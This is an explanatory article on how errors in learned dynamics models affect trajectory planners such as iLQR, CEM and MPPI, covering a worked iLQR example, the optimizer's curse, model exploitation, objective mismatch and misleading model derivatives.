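# Model error in planning with learned dynamics, and regularising the model's curvature

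## Learned dynamics models, trajectory optimisation and iLQR

In model-based planning, an agent, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a program acting in a simulator, predicts the consequences of its possible actions and picks the actions with the best predicted consequences. Its predictions come from a dynamics model, a function that takes the current situation and an action and returns the next situation. For a well-understood machine, an engineer can derive this function from the laws of mechanics. When nobody knows the equations, or a camera is the only sensor, engineers can instead fit a learned dynamics model to recorded data, usually with a neural network.

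Every learned model is somewhat wrong, and planning exposes its errors more than ordinary prediction does. A planner compares many action sequences and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome, which may look best only because the prediction is wrong. Some planners, such as the iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), also use the model's derivatives, which can be wrong even where its predictions are accurate. One remedy is to train the model so that its derivatives change slowly, though whether this helps depends on what the planner computes from the model.

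### States, actions and a model fitted to data

The state $x_t$ is the list of numbers that describes the system at time step $t$. In the cart-pole problem, a standard test in which a cart on a rail has to swing up a hinged pole and balance it, the state holds the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action $u_t$ is whatever the agent controls, here the horizontal force on the cart. A cost function puts a number on how undesirable each state and action is, and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The total cost of a trajectory is

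$$J=\Phi(x_T)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell(x_t,u_t).$$

The running cost $\ell$ typically penalises distance from a target and effort, and the terminal cost $\Phi$ depends on where the trajectory ends. A trajectory optimiser, or planner for short, is an algorithm that searches for the action sequence with the lowest $J$. It cannot treat the steps one at a time. As Lee (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, changing one action changes the next state and, through it, every later state, so an action's merit depends on much more than its immediate cost.

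The real system moves according to some function $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$. The planner does not have $f$; it has a learned approximation $\hat f$. To obtain one, researchers record triples of state, action and next state, then adjust the parameters of $\hat f$ until the squared difference between $\hat f(x_t,u_t)$ and the recorded $x_{t+1}$ is small on average. This training concerns single steps only. Planning needs many, so the planner feeds the model's output back in as its next input:

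$$\hat x_1=\hat f(x_0,u_0),\qquad \hat x_{t+1}=\hat f(\hat x_t,u_t).$$

A simulated run of a learned dynamics model is called a rollout. An error in the first step's prediction becomes part of the input to the second step, where the model may add another error.

The dynamics model can be a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. A Gaussian process returns a prediction together with a measure of its uncertainty. In *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Non-Linear Trajectory Optimization*, Cali', Giacomuzzo and colleagues (2025) use Gaussian processes to predict the change from one state to the next. When they plan with iLQR, they use only the mean prediction, because iLQR requires a deterministic model.

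### Control from images

A camera image contains thousands of pixel values, which are very hard to plan with directly. *Prediction, Consistency, Curvature* (Levine, Chow and colleagues, 2019) belongs to a line of work that learns three functions instead of one. An encoder maps the image to a short vector $z$, a dynamics function predicts the next $z$ from the current $z$ and the action, and a decoder turns a $z$ back into an image. The space of these vectors is called the latent space, and a learned dynamics model that works from images in this way is usually called a world model.

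The decoder is optional. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) freeze an image encoder that other researchers had trained, and train only the dynamics function, which predicts the encoding of the next image. To plan, they encode a picture of the goal and search for actions that bring the last predicted latent vector as close as possible to the goal's encoding.

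Physics determines the state variables of a cart-pole and how they evolve. A latent space leaves more freedom, because different encoders can carry the same information about a scene but produce differently shaped dynamics. Levine and colleagues use that freedom, asking which properties a latent space should have for one family of planners, which includes iLQR.

### Open-loop plans and replanning

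In open-loop planning, an agent computes a complete action sequence and executes it without measuring the state again, so it cannot correct its actions if the real system drifts away from the predicted states. Model predictive control (MPC) plans over the same horizon but executes only the first action, then measures the new state and replans. Agrawal and colleagues use a variant that executes the first few actions of each plan before replanning.

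MPC limits how far prediction errors can accumulate, because each new rollout starts from a measurement, but it does not correct the model. Lee gives the example of a robot carrying an unexpected load, which can repeatedly push the motion away from the prediction, however often the controller replans. MPC can use iLQR or any of the other planners below as its inner step.

### Derivatives and the first-order approximation

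The derivative of a function is the rate at which its output changes as its input changes. A dynamics model has several inputs and outputs, and its Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The matrix $A$ is the part of the Jacobian that holds the derivatives of the predicted next state with respect to the state, and $B$ is the part that holds those with respect to the action. A second derivative is the derivative of a derivative, so if a model's second derivatives are large, its Jacobian changes quickly as the state and action change, and the model has high curvature.

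Given the model's prediction and Jacobian at one point $(\bar x,\bar u)$, one can estimate its predictions nearby by extending a straight line:

$$\hat f(\bar x+\delta x,\bar u+\delta u)\approx \hat f(\bar x,\bar u)+A\,\delta x+B\,\delta u.$$

This is the first-order Taylor approximation. It is exact for an affine model. For any other smooth model, the error grows roughly with the square of the deviation and in proportion to the model's second derivatives.

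### How iLQR works

If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic and penalises every action, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) finds the best actions exactly. Few systems of interest are linear. Li and Todorov (2004), in *Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator Design for Nonlinear Biological Movement Systems*, extended LQR to nonlinear systems and tested it on examples including a model of the human arm. Their algorithm, iLQR, makes a linear quadratic approximation of the problem around the current plan, solves it exactly, updates the plan, and repeats. Tassa, Erez and Todorov (2012), in *Synthesis and Stabilization of Complex Behaviors through Online Trajectory Optimization*, used online trajectory optimisation to make simulated humanoids get up from arbitrary positions on the ground, at a seventh of real-time speed on an ordinary PC.

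An iteration begins with a nominal trajectory: the current action sequence $\bar u_0,\dots,\bar u_{T-1}$ and the states $\bar x_0,\dots,\bar x_T$ that the model predicts for it. At the very start, a sequence of zeros will do. The planner computes the Jacobians $A_t$ and $B_t$ at every point along this trajectory, so that small deviations from it obey

$$\delta x_{t+1}\approx A_t\,\delta x_t+B_t\,\delta u_t.$$

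iLQR expands the cost to second order, keeping the first derivatives $\ell_x,\ell_u$ and the second derivatives $\ell_{xx},\ell_{ux},\ell_{uu}$. The approximate problem then has linear dynamics and a quadratic cost.

The backward pass solves this problem from the last step to the first. Let $V(\delta x)$ be the lowest cost obtainable from some step onwards if the state there deviates from the nominal one by $\delta x$. At the final step $V$ is just the terminal cost, with slope $V_x=\Phi_x$ and second derivative $V_{xx}=\Phi_{xx}$. One step earlier, the cost still to come is the running cost plus the next step's $V$. With a prime marking quantities from the next step, its coefficients are

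$$Q_x=\ell_x+A^\top V_x',\qquad Q_u=\ell_u+B^\top V_x',$$
$$Q_{xx}=\ell_{xx}+A^\top V_{xx}'A,\qquad Q_{ux}=\ell_{ux}+B^\top V_{xx}'A,\qquad Q_{uu}=\ell_{uu}+B^\top V_{xx}'B.$$

$Q_u$ is the slope of the remaining cost with respect to the current action, and $Q_{uu}$ is the rate at which that slope changes. A parabola with slope $Q_u$ and second derivative $Q_{uu}$ has its lowest point at a distance $-Q_u/Q_{uu}$, and the matrix version of this rule gives the best change of action:

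$$\delta u^*=k+K\,\delta x,\qquad k=-Q_{uu}^{-1}Q_u,\qquad K=-Q_{uu}^{-1}Q_{ux}.$$

The feedforward term $k$ shifts the planned action. The feedback gain $K$ adds a response to whatever deviation the state has picked up by then. Substituting this rule back gives the slope and second derivative of $V$ at the current step,

$$V_x=Q_x-Q_{ux}^\top Q_{uu}^{-1}Q_u,\qquad V_{xx}=Q_{xx}-Q_{ux}^\top Q_{uu}^{-1}Q_{ux},$$

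and the recursion moves one step earlier. All of this presupposes that the parabola opens upwards, which in matrix terms means that $Q_{uu}$ is positive definite. Far from a solution it may not be, and a common remedy is to add a positive multiple of the identity matrix to $Q_{uu}$, which also shortens the step.

The forward pass tries the new rule out on the full nonlinear model. Starting from the same initial state, it applies

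$$u_t=\bar u_t+\alpha k_t+K_t(x_t-\bar x_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\hat f(x_t,u_t),$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the proposed change to make. A line search chooses its value. In the version that Haas-Heger and van den Berg (2026) describe in *Square Root Gauss-Newton iLQR*, the search begins at $\alpha=1$ and halves it until the cost of the rollout has fallen by enough. The accepted rollout becomes the next nominal trajectory, and the cycle repeats until the improvements are negligible.

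Differential dynamic programming (DDP), an older related algorithm, also keeps the second derivatives of the dynamics. They enter $Q_{xx}$, $Q_{ux}$ and $Q_{uu}$ as extra terms, each multiplied by an entry of $V_x'$. iLQR drops these terms and needs only the Jacobian, so it takes less computation but does not account for the model's curvature. Both algorithms improve a plan locally, so the result depends on the starting point. In Lee's example, a pendulum starts hanging straight down with zero torque. By symmetry, the cost has no slope there towards a clockwise or an anticlockwise swing, so the algorithm may never move away from this initial plan.

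### A worked example

In this example, the state and action are scalars, and the learned model is $\hat f(x,u)=\tfrac12x^2+u$. The system starts at $x_0=2$, the horizon is two steps, the running cost is $\tfrac12u^2$ and the terminal cost is $\tfrac12x_2^2$. The aim is to bring the final state near zero without large actions. The model's Jacobians are $A=x$ and $B=1$, and its second derivative with respect to the state is 1 everywhere.

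With both actions at zero, the model predicts $x_1=2$ and $x_2=2$, at a cost of 2. This is the nominal trajectory, and $A=2$ along it. The terminal cost gives $V_x=2$ and $V_{xx}=1$. For the second action,

$$Q_u=0+1\cdot2=2,\qquad Q_{uu}=1+1\cdot1\cdot1=2,\qquad Q_{ux}=1\cdot1\cdot2=2,$$

so $k_1=-1$ and $K_1=-1$. Updating gives $V_x=4-2=2$ and $V_{xx}=4-2=2$. For the first action, $Q_u=2$ and $Q_{uu}=1+2=3$, so $k_0=-\tfrac23$. Its feedback gain plays no part, because the initial state is fixed.

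The forward pass with $\alpha=1$ sets $u_0=-0.667$, and the model moves to $x_1=1.333$. This is $0.667$ below the nominal state, so the feedback gain changes the second action from $-1$ to $u_1=-1+0.667=-0.333$. The model then predicts $x_2=0.889-0.333=0.556$. The cost drops from 2 to 0.432. The quadratic approximation predicted a cost of 0.333, so the step achieved 94 per cent of the expected improvement, and the line search accepts it. A second iteration, with fresh Jacobians along the new trajectory, lowers the cost to 0.4187, compared with a true minimum of 0.4186 for this model.

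### Gradient-based and sampling-based planners

A gradient-based planner also uses the Jacobians, but only to find out which way is downhill. It rolls the model forward and then passes a vector $\lambda$ backwards along the trajectory, starting from $\lambda_T=\Phi_x$:

$$\lambda_t=\ell_x+A_t^\top\lambda_{t+1},\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u_t}=\ell_u+B_t^\top\lambda_{t+1}.$$

Each action then moves a small distance against its derivative, and the procedure repeats. In the example above, the derivative of the cost with respect to the first action is 4, twice the value of $Q_u$, because the plain derivative holds the second action fixed, whereas iLQR's $Q_u$ accounts for the second action adjusting too. The backward recursion multiplies Jacobians together, and over a long horizon their product can become very large or very small, which makes the descent erratic or slow.

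A sampling-based planner needs no derivatives. It tries many action sequences in the model and moves towards those that came out cheapest. The cross-entropy method (CEM) draws sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them by predicted cost, keeps the best few (the elite set), fits a new distribution to these, and draws again. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, for instance, run four rounds of about 250 sequences for each decision in the sampling-only planner of their main comparison, fitting to the best 32 each time. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) discards nothing. In the form given in *Sampling at Scale* (2026), it adds random perturbations $\epsilon^{(j)}$ to the current plan, computes the cost $J^{(j)}$ of each perturbed sequence, and updates the plan by a weighted average:

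$$u_t\leftarrow u_t+\sum_j w_j\,\epsilon_t^{(j)},\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp(-\beta J^{(j)})}{\sum_r\exp(-\beta J^{(r)})}.$$

A large $\beta$ concentrates the weight on the lowest-cost sequences. Lee's derivation includes a correction for centring the samples on the current plan, and Lee warns that informal implementations easily omit it.

Sampling-based planning is simple but needs many rollouts. If one sequence in a thousand is good, a thousand independent draws will contain no good sequence 37 per cent of the time. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares planners on the same world model. CEM and MPPI each use 9,000 rollouts per decision, while a gradient-based planner uses 3,000 rollouts and as many backward passes. Fewer rollouts don't necessarily mean faster decisions, though, because a graphics processor can run sampled sequences in parallel, while gradient steps must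 run one after another. Cai and colleagues gave plain CEM and a version with added gradient steps the same nominal budget, and measured median decision times of 8 milliseconds for plain CEM and 41 milliseconds for the version with gradient steps.

Gradient-based planning is older than sampling-based planning; *Dream-MPC* (2026) traces it to work by Kelley in 1960. With learned models, it has mostly done worse than sampling methods such as CEM and MPPI, which became the usual choice. This is surprising because a derivative carries information that a sampled cost does not. A possible explanation is that the derivatives of learned models are often poor.

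### Model error and linearisation error

Two kinds of error make iLQR's calculations differ from the real system's behaviour. Model error is the difference between what the learned model predicts and what the real system does. Linearisation error is the difference between the learned model and its first-order approximation around the nominal trajectory.

The worked example has both linearisation error and model error if the real system applies only four fifths of each commanded action, so that $f(x,u)=\tfrac12x^2+0.8u$. For the actions $-0.667$ and $-0.333$, the linear approximation predicts a final state of 0.333, the learned model predicts 0.556, and the real system ends at 0.809. The gap of 0.222 between the two predictions is linearisation error, and it equals half the model's second derivative times the square of the deviation at $x_1$. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the deviation halves and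 the gap shrinks to a quarter, 0.056. The gap from 0.556 to 0.809 is model error, and the planner cannot detect it with any choice of $\alpha$.

The line search checks the quadratic approximation against a rollout of $\hat f$, so it can catch a step that strays too far from the nominal trajectory, though this means smaller steps and more iterations. It cannot detect errors in $\hat f$ itself, because it has no access to the true dynamics $f$. *Neural-iLQR* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that, on the cart-pole, conventional iLQR balances the pole when its model has the right physical parameters and fails when they are wrong. In the paper's own method, the forward pass runs on the simulated system itself, and the neural network supplies only the derivatives for the backward pass. This lets the line search check each step against the true dynamics, but it requires a system on which one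 can try out every candidate plan.

Sampling-based planners never linearise, so they have no linearisation error. They can still suffer from what Cai and colleagues call search error, where the sampling misses an action sequence that the model scores as better. Cai and colleagues distinguish this from ranking error, where the model gives higher scores to sequences that turn out worse in the environment. Ranking error comes from model error and can affect every planner here. A more thorough search can lead to worse plans by finding more of the sequences that the model scores too highly, a failure known as model exploitation.

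Levine and colleagues argue that dynamics learned for iLQR should have low curvature, because the algorithm implicitly assumes that they are close to linear around the current trajectory. They therefore add a curvature penalty to the training loss, based on the gap between the latent dynamics and their first-order approximation at nearby points. The penalty acts on linearisation error, so a model can minimise it and still mispredict the real system. If $\hat f$ were linear, for example, iLQR would solve the planning problem for the model in one iteration, even if the real system behaved differently.

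## How a planner exploits errors in its model

An agent can also exploit model errors when it uses the model to train a policy, a fixed rule for acting, instead of planning afresh at each step. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives. In early runs, the controller found movements that made half-formed fireballs vanish, which works only in the model. When Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the model's randomness almost to zero, its monsters stopped shooting. The controller then averaged 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100 in the model, but only 193 in the real game, where random play averages 210. Training in a noisier version of the model lowered the average score in the model to 918 but raised it in the real game to 1,092.

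*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a formal definition. Let $J_f(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under the real dynamics, and $J_{\hat f}(\pi)$ its average total reward in the learned model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

$$J_f(\pi)>J_f(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat f}(\pi')>J_{\hat f}(\pi),$$

so that the worse policy looks better in the model. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable once the set of policies is large. If policies may change from one time step to the next, for instance, the only models that escape are those that order all policies exactly as the real system does, apart from degenerate cases in which every policy is worth the same. But a single misordered pair among millions satisfies the definition, which leaves open how often a planner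 will run into one.

### The selection effect

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each with a true value of 0, and the model's value estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error, so it typically overestimates that plan's value by about 3.2. With 10 plans, the overestimate is typically about 1.5.

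Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. For $N$ plans and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overestimate is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which grows slowly with the number of plans. Halving the noise halves the overestimate. A planner that compares 1,000 plans would have to cut them to about 12 to get the same reduction.

Real plans differ in value, and this helps the planner. If the true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation $\tau$ and independently of the errors, then on average a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the winner's apparent value is real. For 1,000 plans and $\sigma=1$:

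| Spread of true values ($\tau$) | Chosen plan looks worth | Chosen plan delivers | Best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 |

The planner is overconfident in every row, but it still chooses well where the plans differ a lot. Only errors that differ between plans affect its choice. If the model overrates every plan by 5, their order stays the same. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching guarantee for planners: the chosen plan's expected real cost exceeds the best available by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The proof assumes that the candidates are fixed in advance. CEM and gradient-based planners break this assumption, because each round of search moves towards plans the model scored well in the previous round.

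A larger search improves the expected result if the model's predictions are equally reliable for every plan. For $\tau=\sigma=1$, the planner gets 1.1 on average from 10 plans and 2.3 from 1,000. But the real result gets worse if the model predicts the extra plans' values badly. Suppose the planner chooses among 10 familiar plans whose values have standard deviation 1 and are predicted perfectly. It picks the best and gets about 1.5 on average. If the search also includes 1,000 unfamiliar plans, all worth 0, whose predicted values have errors with standard deviation 1, then the predicted values of all 1,010 plans follow the same distribution. The planner therefore picks a familiar plan only 1 per cent of the time, and its expected result drops almost to 0. Learned models tend to be accurate near their training data and less accurate elsewhere, and a wider search includes more plans far from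 that data.

### Many small changes in one direction

A gradient-based planner can construct a plan that scores better under its model than it would in reality, rather than finding one by chance. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo et al., 2019) compares planning to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes tiny changes to an image's pixels until a classifier mislabels it. The planner attacks its own model in the same way, by changing actions instead of pixels.

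Let $\epsilon(u)$ be the model's optimism about a plan $u$, meaning the plan's true cost minus its predicted cost. The plan consists of $n$ numbers, and a small change $\delta$ to any one of them changes the optimism by $g\delta$ or $-g\delta$. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the optimism typically changes by about $\sqrt n\,g\delta$. If every change has the sign that increases optimism, the effects add up to $n\,g\delta$. The coordinated change therefore has about $\sqrt n$ times the typical effect of a random one of the same size, although no single action has moved far. This factor is 1 for a plan of one number and 30 for a plan of 900.

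The planner follows the gradient of the predicted cost $C_{\text{pred}}$, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, split this into two parts:

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}=-\nabla C_{\text{true}}+\nabla\epsilon.$$

The first part improves the plan, and the second makes the model's cost prediction more optimistic. The planner can compute only their sum. Real improvements also add up across many actions, so the first part may well dominate early in the search. Near a plan that is good under the true cost, though, $\nabla C_{\text{true}}$ shrinks towards zero while $\nabla\epsilon$ need not, so further steps mostly make the prediction more optimistic.

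Boney and colleagues found such a contrast between two simulated tasks. On the cart-pole, which has a single action variable, neither CEM nor Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, exploited the model. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six controlled joints, Adam found plans whose predicted rewards far exceeded the real ones, and CEM did so to a lesser degree. The cart-pole model was also already very good after a few episodes, so the tasks differed in more than the number of action variables. In a later test with half-cheetah models trained for 300 episodes, CEM achieved an average return of 10,955, while Adam's actions drove the simulator into unstable states.

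### The chemical reactor

Boney and colleagues' main demonstration uses a simulated chemical plant, a benchmark from the 1990s. Two gases react in a single vessel to form a liquid product. The controller sets three valves, two on the feeds and one on an outlet, and reads ten measurements, including flow rates, pressure and composition. It must raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour as fast as possible while keeping the pressure below the shutdown limit of 3,000 kPa.

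Boney and colleagues collected training data by running the plant for about half a million time steps under conventional feedback controllers, which steered it towards randomly generated targets. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict the next measurements from the valve settings and current measurements. The network had one layer of 80 units.

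The plan covered 30 hours in 300 steps, with 900 valve settings in total. The search started from the settings that the conventional controllers produced when run on the model. It then used 10,000 iterations of Adam to minimise the distance from target values for production, pressure and the composition of the outlet stream. Boney and colleagues executed the whole plan open loop. The optimised valve signals changed abruptly. The real trajectory departed widely from the predicted one and violated the pressure limit.

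They then repeated the search with the same model and an added penalty on trajectories unlike the training data. This time the plant stayed close to the prediction and reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under the conventional controllers. The model was therefore good enough to produce a good plan, but the search without the penalty had returned a worse one. The demonstration covers a single planning problem, and replanning would have limited the drift. But Boney and colleagues argue that replanning can also make exploitation worse. Each new search usually starts from the previous solution, so the plan is optimised for more rounds before the agent acts on it.

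### Searching harder

Liu and colleagues tracked this process in a 2026 world model for a simulated maze. They started from 720 states, stopped a gradient-based planner after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps, and executed the plan from each stop. The real distance from the target, measured in latent space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between predicted and real distance grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

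The same model could still tell good plans from bad ones when the plans did not come from gradient search. At 300 states, Liu and colleagues executed eight plans from each of several sources and compared the model's ranking with the real one. The rank correlation was 0.41 for action sequences recorded in the training data, but −0.03 for plans produced by gradient search, among which the model picked the best of the eight 12.0 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent by chance. Part of this drop may arise because optimised plans resemble one another, which makes them harder to rank. The model's pick among the recorded sequences nevertheless ended farther from the target (30.1) than its pick among the optimised plans (24.3), because the recorded sequences had not been chosen to reach that target. The model's picks ended closest to the target, at 23.0, when the plans came from a network trained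 to propose actions that lead from a given state to a given goal.

Whether a harder search helps therefore depends on why the planner failed. Jia and colleagues distinguish search errors from ranking errors by computing the model's predicted cost for a plan known to succeed. If that cost is lower than the predicted cost of every candidate the planner tried, the failure is a search error. Otherwise, it is a ranking error, caused by the model's scores. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, search errors accounted for 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 of the first model's failures were ranking errors. In such failures, the median real cost of the lowest-cost candidates was 2.3 times the predicted cost.

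Jia and colleagues then gave CEM four times as many samples. With the first model, successes rose from 62 to 70 of 96 on PushT but went from 45 to 43 of 112 on Meta-World, although the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of the 112 Meta-World tasks. With the second model, successes rose from 68 to 70 on PushT and from 27 to 34 on Meta-World, though the Meta-World rise could be chance. The share of failures due to bad scores depends on the model as well as the task. On PushT, it rose from 22 to 91 per cent when Jia and colleagues degraded the first model by storing its parameters at lower numerical precision.

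A few more planning updates can turn a success into a failure. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) varied the number of updates that a gradient-based planner made at one decision on PushT. The planner succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 updates, in 8 cases with 8 updates and in 7 cases with 12. In the two cases that went from success to failure, the predicted cost had fallen by about half or more. Both cases came from the same scene, so this evidence is close to anecdotal.

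Planners that use derivatives do not always exploit a model more than planners that use sampling. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tests a planner that, like iLQR, repeatedly solves a simplified problem built from the model's derivatives. With a horizon of 10 steps, this planner overestimated its return by 2.05, while the others overestimated theirs by up to 2.19. At longer horizons, its plain version overestimated the most, but by a small margin. All the planners shared a learned estimate of future reward that was deliberately biased upwards, which may account for much of the overestimate.

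### Errors that grow along a rollout

The selection example gave each plan a single error. In practice, a plan's error builds up over its rollout. Let $e_t$ be the distance between predicted and real state at step $t$, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in one step from a real state, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which the model can stretch the distance between two states, known as its Lipschitz constant. The old error gets stretched and a new one joins it, so

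$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+\varepsilon,\qquad e_h\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{h-1}).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 50 steps, the bound is 0.1 for $L=0.9$, 0.5 for $L=1$ and 11.6 for $L=1.1$. Models with the same one-step accuracy can therefore differ greatly in accuracy over a whole plan. The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the errors are in the same direction. Errors often partly cancel on recorded trajectories, but a planner looks for the action sequences with the best predicted outcome, and these can include ones where the errors reinforce each other.

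To avoid this build-up of error, Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues trained networks to predict the state many steps ahead directly, without feeding predictions back in (*Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*). On a simulated cart-pole, robot arm and quadrotor, direct prediction was 5 to 10 times as accurate as repeated one-step prediction beyond about 50 steps. The network takes a feedback controller's settings as input instead of individual actions, so it cannot simply replace the one-step model in iLQR.

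A rollout can also lose information that the plan depends on. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) examines a single training run of one world model for simulated driving, which could detect obstacles from current observations. Over 15 predicted steps, the signal for whether an obstacle was present weakened by 57 per cent. Without extra information, the planner avoided none of the obstacles.

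Shorter rollouts leave less room for model error, but they can make distant goals harder to reach. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a planner that looked five steps ahead on Meta-World tasks that take 16 to 53 control steps. It reached distant goals in 23 per cent of episodes open loop and 30 per cent with replanning. Extending the rollout as far as the goal raised success to 47 per cent, despite the extra room for error. They also replaced the learned model with the simulator, which has no model error. Success still fell from 92 to 41 per cent when the target moved from five steps away to twenty, because candidates that stop far short of a target are hard to tell apart by their distance from it. The cost function therefore causes some failures that look like model error.

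### Objective mismatch

Researchers usually train a dynamics model to predict the next state, then judge the agent by how well it performs its task. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether better predictions lead to better task performance. They collected 1,000 models of the cart-pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah. For each model, they measured the likelihood it assigned to recorded next states, which is higher for better predictions, and the average reward over ten trials when CEM planned with it.

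Model accuracy left most of the variation in reward unexplained. On the cart-pole, the correlation between accuracy and reward was 0.59 when the test data came from expert trajectories, 0.34 when the data came from the learning agent's own attempts, and −0.06 when they covered the whole state space. For the half-cheetah, the figures were 0.07, 0.46 and 0.19. Accuracy was related to reward mostly when it was measured on data close to what the agent would meet while doing the task.

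Lambert and colleagues also took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce exactly this model, but the training loss does not rule it out.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2022), in *Mismatched No More*, point out that even if a model is accurate overall, its few errors can be in the states the agent seeks out, while an inaccurate model can be harmless if its errors are in states the agent never visits. They propose training the model and the policy on one shared objective, so that improving either raises a lower bound on the real return.

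Larger models and longer training have not removed the problem. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, continued the training of six released world models in three ways. They then had each of the 18 resulting models choose from the same sets of 128 plans, whose real outcomes they had simulated. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but the choice of plans improved significantly in only 7. In two cases, the error fell by 23 per cent. One model, tested on PushT, closed half the gap between its earlier choices and those made using the true outcomes, while the other, which had to move a cube, chose no better than before.

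The selection effect explains how this can happen. Much of a model's error is shared by all the plans available in a given state, and reducing that shared error barely changes how the plans rank. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that shared error was larger than plan-specific error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In 6 of those 14, correcting only the plan-specific error gave a better ranking than correcting the shared error. The paper found the reverse on two tasks with a different model and a different test, so shared error is not always harmless. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) controlled where errors occurred in a small grid world. Across 55 models, total prediction error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with planning success, compared with −0.84 for error in the variables that affect decisions. Two models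 whose total error differed by 1 per cent had success rates of 97 and 37 per cent.

### Predicted and real success

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a robot world model predicts success for actions that fail. Successful demonstrations of simulated tabletop tasks were altered, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, and then run to see which failed. A released world model gave 79 per cent of 484 failing sequences a success value above one half, and did no better than chance at telling them from sequences that succeeded. On a harder set of tasks the same model overrated only 2.5 per cent of failures, but also gave low values to nearly every success. A planner that ranked actions by these values would be close to the case in the top row of the table above, where the apparent differences between plans are all noise.

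Xu and colleagues then added failed executions to the training data. On the first set of tasks, the share of failures that the model overrated dropped to 30 per cent, and the model became clearly better than chance at telling failures from successes. On a physical robot arm, a model fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations predicted images resembling success for 27 of 30 failures, while a model also trained on failures did so for 10.

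Other measurements are more encouraging. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted and simulated success rates for four robot policies on two-armed tasks. The baseline world models often showed a finished task after a failed grasp, and their predicted success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average. The paper's training method reduced this error to 7.1 points. In *PlayWorld* (2026), a world model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.88 with those of real robots across a range of policies. These results are compatible with severe exploitation in planning, because evaluating a few existing policies selects only weakly for actions that exploit the model's errors, whereas a planner may search through thousands of action sequences before every move.

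## Why accurate predictions can come with misleading derivatives

The measurements so far concerned errors in predicted states, costs and success rates. iLQR and gradient-based planners also depend on the model's Jacobian. Ordinary training does not test the Jacobian, because recorded transitions contain no derivatives to compare it with. The Jacobian error is the difference between the learned model's Jacobian and the real system's. This part of model error can be large even where the model's predictions are very accurate.

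### A small ripple with steep slopes

Suppose that a learned model matches the real system except for a fine ripple:

$$\hat f(x)=f(x)+0.001\sin(1000x).$$

Suppose a learned model equals the true function plus a ripple, $0.001\sin(1000x)$. Its predictions are off by at most 0.001. But the derivative of the ripple is $\cos(1000x)$, so the model's slope is off by up to 1. If the real slope is 0.5, the model's slope swings from 1.5 to −0.5 and back about every 0.006 units of $x$.

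More accurate predictions do not guarantee more accurate slopes. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026), a paper on training a simulated humanoid robot to copy recorded movements, gives the example of a prediction error $\varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon^2)$. Its slope reaches $1/\varepsilon$, so as the prediction error shrinks to zero, the slope error grows without limit.

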